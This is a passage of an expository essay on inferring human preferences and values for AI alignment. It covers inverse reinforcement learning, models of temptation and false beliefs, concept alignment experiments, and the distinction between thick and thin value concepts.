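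where c is the length of the extra instructions. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe Maria's biases in detail. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable explanation is longer than the others but don't prove it. The reversed explanation is a problem either way.

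The result also assumes a programming language in which these small changes are easy to write. In a language with a single instruction for the reasonable explanation, that explanation would be the shortest. The human language of thought might be a little like this. If "trying to get what you want" is a primitive, while "trying to get what you don't want" has to be built from several parts, then the ordinary explanation of Maria's trip is simpler for us. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. If those assumptions come from our primitives, then people can infer each other's values because they have the right primitives, and a machine with different ones could search for the simplest program and infer the wrong values.

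Behaviour leaves some questions open even when a person plans perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for changing a reward function without changing the best course of action:

new reward = old reward + β × h(next state) − h(current state)

Here h is any function that gives each state a number, and β is how much the person values the next step compared with the present one. Suppose β is 1 and Bob passes a corner on his way to the café. If we give the corner a value of 4, he gains 4 points when he reaches it and loses 4 when he leaves, so the total for his trip stays the same. We could resolve ambiguities like this by watching Bob in enough different surroundings, such as a street where he could choose to stay at the corner. But this wouldn't distinguish Bob from someone who minimised the same rewards with their signs reversed, because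 the two would behave the same way in any surroundings.

### Why labels help

Concept learners avoid this problem because someone labels their examples. In the wudsy experiment, a learner who found out that a blue circle was wudsy could reject the rule "not blue". Maria's train ride has no label marking it as a good choice.

However, labels help only if the learner trusts them. The Rational Rules model allows for an occasional wrong label. If it also allowed for every label being wrong, "blue" with correct labels would fit the examples just as well as "not blue" with reversed labels. Concept learners can usually assume that their teacher is trying to help. Similarly, we could ask Maria what she wants and assume that she knows and will tell the truth. This would be especially useful for someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit, because their actions alone would suggest that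 they want to smoke.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of label: the rewards behind each example of behaviour. A model trained on these pairs learns to infer the rewards behind new behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it could do this even from very poor demonstrations, about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method doesn't require a theory of why people make mistakes, but they do have to make the same kinds of mistakes as in the training data. Someone also has to know the rewards in the training data, which is possible if researchers set the task, but nobody has a list of the true rewards behind people's choices about family or work.

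### Making assumptions about mistakes

Without labels, a learner has to assume something about how people plan, and the simplest assumption is that they plan well. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to search for reward functions written in Python. A language model writes programs that should give high scores to situations from expert demonstrations and low scores to situations from random behaviour, then keeps revising the most successful ones. In four simulated movement tasks, agents trained with these programs scored 77 to 98 percent as high as agents trained with the true rewards. A search through programs can therefore work well when the demonstrator is an expert, but it would find a program that rewards failure if the demonstrator were trying to fail.

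Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for two common human failings, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. They write a probabilistic program that models how a person with these failings chooses, then use inverse planning to infer the person's preferences, beliefs and biases together.

In their model of temptation, a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and Alice assigns a value of 16 to a meal at a vegetarian café and 10 to a doughnut. When the café is five steps away and the doughnut shop is three, the café is worth 16/6, or about 2.7, and the doughnut is worth 10/4, or 2.5, so she sets off for the café. But her route passes the doughnut shop. At its door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, now two steps away, is worth only about 5.3,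 so she goes in. Beth, who has the same preferences but knows she would give in, takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

The researchers compared the model with people in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew which places were open, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for Beth's.
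- Another 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They most often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking one doughnut shop more than another. The model's three most probable kinds of explanation were also people's three most common.
- Another 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and take the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54 percent of participants agreed.

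The last result is weak, because 54 percent is close to an even split. But if people had only counted choices, nearly all would have said the person preferred doughnuts. People therefore seem to consider how someone plans when they infer what that person wants.

The model still relies on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. Its setting for how reliably people choose runs from completely random to perfect, and excludes negative values, which would describe people who tend to choose what they like least. Evans and colleagues also test the model against human judgements, and say that researchers need to develop alternatives to this standard. If people share a mistaken assumption about one another, the model could match their judgements and still be wrong about what someone wants.

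A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of someone who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person would stay away whichever reward they preferred, so their behaviour wouldn't reveal their preference. An optimist would take the risk and head for the reward they preferred.

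But Schwarzer and colleagues describe earlier work showing that in some settings, even a tiny error in the assumed model of how people behave can lead to an enormous error in the inferred rewards.

We could look for a principle that explains people's biases instead of listing them one by one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, make sense because they save the effort of planning. They think this assumption might identify preferences where simplicity can't. If it does, it will be because it assumes people use their abilities to get what they want. The limits alone wouldn't be enough, because picking the worst option takes as much thought as picking the best. Armstrong and Mindermann considered similar ideas and thought they would be extremely difficult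 to put into practice.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She might want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If we could see which calculation she made, we could tell what she wanted. But we would first need to know what the parts of the calculation stood for, which is hard to find out from a brain. This is one reason it matters how the mind represents wants, as well as which choices they lead to.

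### Does it help to share people's concepts?

A learner can also misunderstand what people want because it doesn't know how they see the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Alice wants to go to a bakery in a courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to a fast-food restaurant instead. An observer who assumes she knows about the route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

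The researchers' model infers Alice's rewards and her understanding of the situation together:

P(rewards, understanding | route) ∝ P(route | rewards, understanding) × P(rewards, understanding)

They tested it using mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the obstacles had gaps that a person could walk through but might not notice. In the hardest case, someone preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the gaps, so they reached it in only one of three mazes. The model correctly inferred a preference for pink, while a model based only on rewards assigned a high probability to a preference for yellow.

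The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people. In this case, 70 percent correctly inferred a preference for pink, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the three easier cases. People's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the model that accounted for understanding and at 0.76 with the model that didn't, but each correlation comes from only four cases. The instructions also told participants that people might overlook the gaps and would always pick their favourite colour if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can combine these assumptions, but not that they would make them without being told them.

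In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a machine learns values better if it groups actions as people do. Of the 400 people they recruited, half rated how similar pairs of actions were, and the other half rated the actions for one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. The 50 actions included refusing to pay a taxi driver and stealing a coin from a shopkeeper.

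The machine learner started with a table from one of 20 language models showing how similar the actions were. It then made 1,000 choices from among 25 of the actions. After each choice, it received a score close to people's average rating of that action. If it got a low score for stealing, it would also predict a low score for similar actions. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions.

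For nine of the ten qualities, learners whose tables were more like people's similarity ratings tended to choose better among the new actions. The correlations ranged from about 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because an action that is hard for one person can be easy for another. The researchers also compared a table of people's own similarity ratings with one based only on the length of each description:

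| Result for morality on new actions | Human similarity | Length of description |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of chosen actions (0–100) | 71 | 52 |
| Choices rated below 50, out of 1,000 | 18 | 438 |

This is good evidence that a suitable set of similarities helps a machine generalise from people's ratings. But people may have rated two actions as similar partly because both seemed wrong, so the table may already have contained some of the moral information. The learner also received ratings directly, so it never had to infer from people's behaviour what they wanted. Since it relied on similarities, its success fits the theory that concepts are vectors at least as well as the theory that they are programs.

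The task may also be too easy for large language models. When Wynn and colleagues let nine of them choose actions directly, most chose fewer than one immoral action on average. The participants were all English speakers in the United States, so the results don't show how well either method would work for people with different values.

### Are preferences enough?

Even if a learner inferred every preference correctly, it might not understand the values behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why. Suppose two friends prefer the same film to another, one friend because it is funnier and the other because it is more beautiful. They may still disagree about a third film that is funny but ugly.

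Concepts such as beauty, honesty and helpfulness are "thick", meaning they both describe and evaluate. Some seem to require several steps of thought. To judge whether an action is helpful, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action makes it easier. To judge whether everyone could act in a certain way, we have to imagine what would happen if they did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that we may need a language of thought to represent these concepts.

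They propose that people make decisions in three stages. First, people evaluate the options separately using different concepts. Then they weigh these evaluations against each other, if they can, and finally they choose what to do. Sometimes people can't complete the second stage. For example, someone might have to choose between poverty in a democracy and a comfortable life in a country without political freedom, and be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function also leaves out which values depend on which.

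Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this as a way to model decisions, but they don't test it against people's choices. They also acknowledge that people may skip some stages when they act from habit. A utility function can include some of the missing detail if it scores beauty and humour separately before adding the scores, but this still requires the assumption that people can always trade one for the other.

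*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) applies the objection to the way companies train language models on people's choices between answers. These methods usually treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone, and they leave the values that shape those preferences unexamined.

A richer description of values would be more faithful to people but would make the search harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person might like apples more than oranges. If a utility function can score whole sequences of actions, another explanation is that it gives a score of 1 to buying exactly ten apples followed by two oranges, and 0 to everything else. Both explanations fit the purchases, but they make different predictions about the next trip to the shop. The more a language can express, the more explanations of this kind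 it allows, so a learner that represents thick concepts must rely even more on what people say and on knowledge of how they think.
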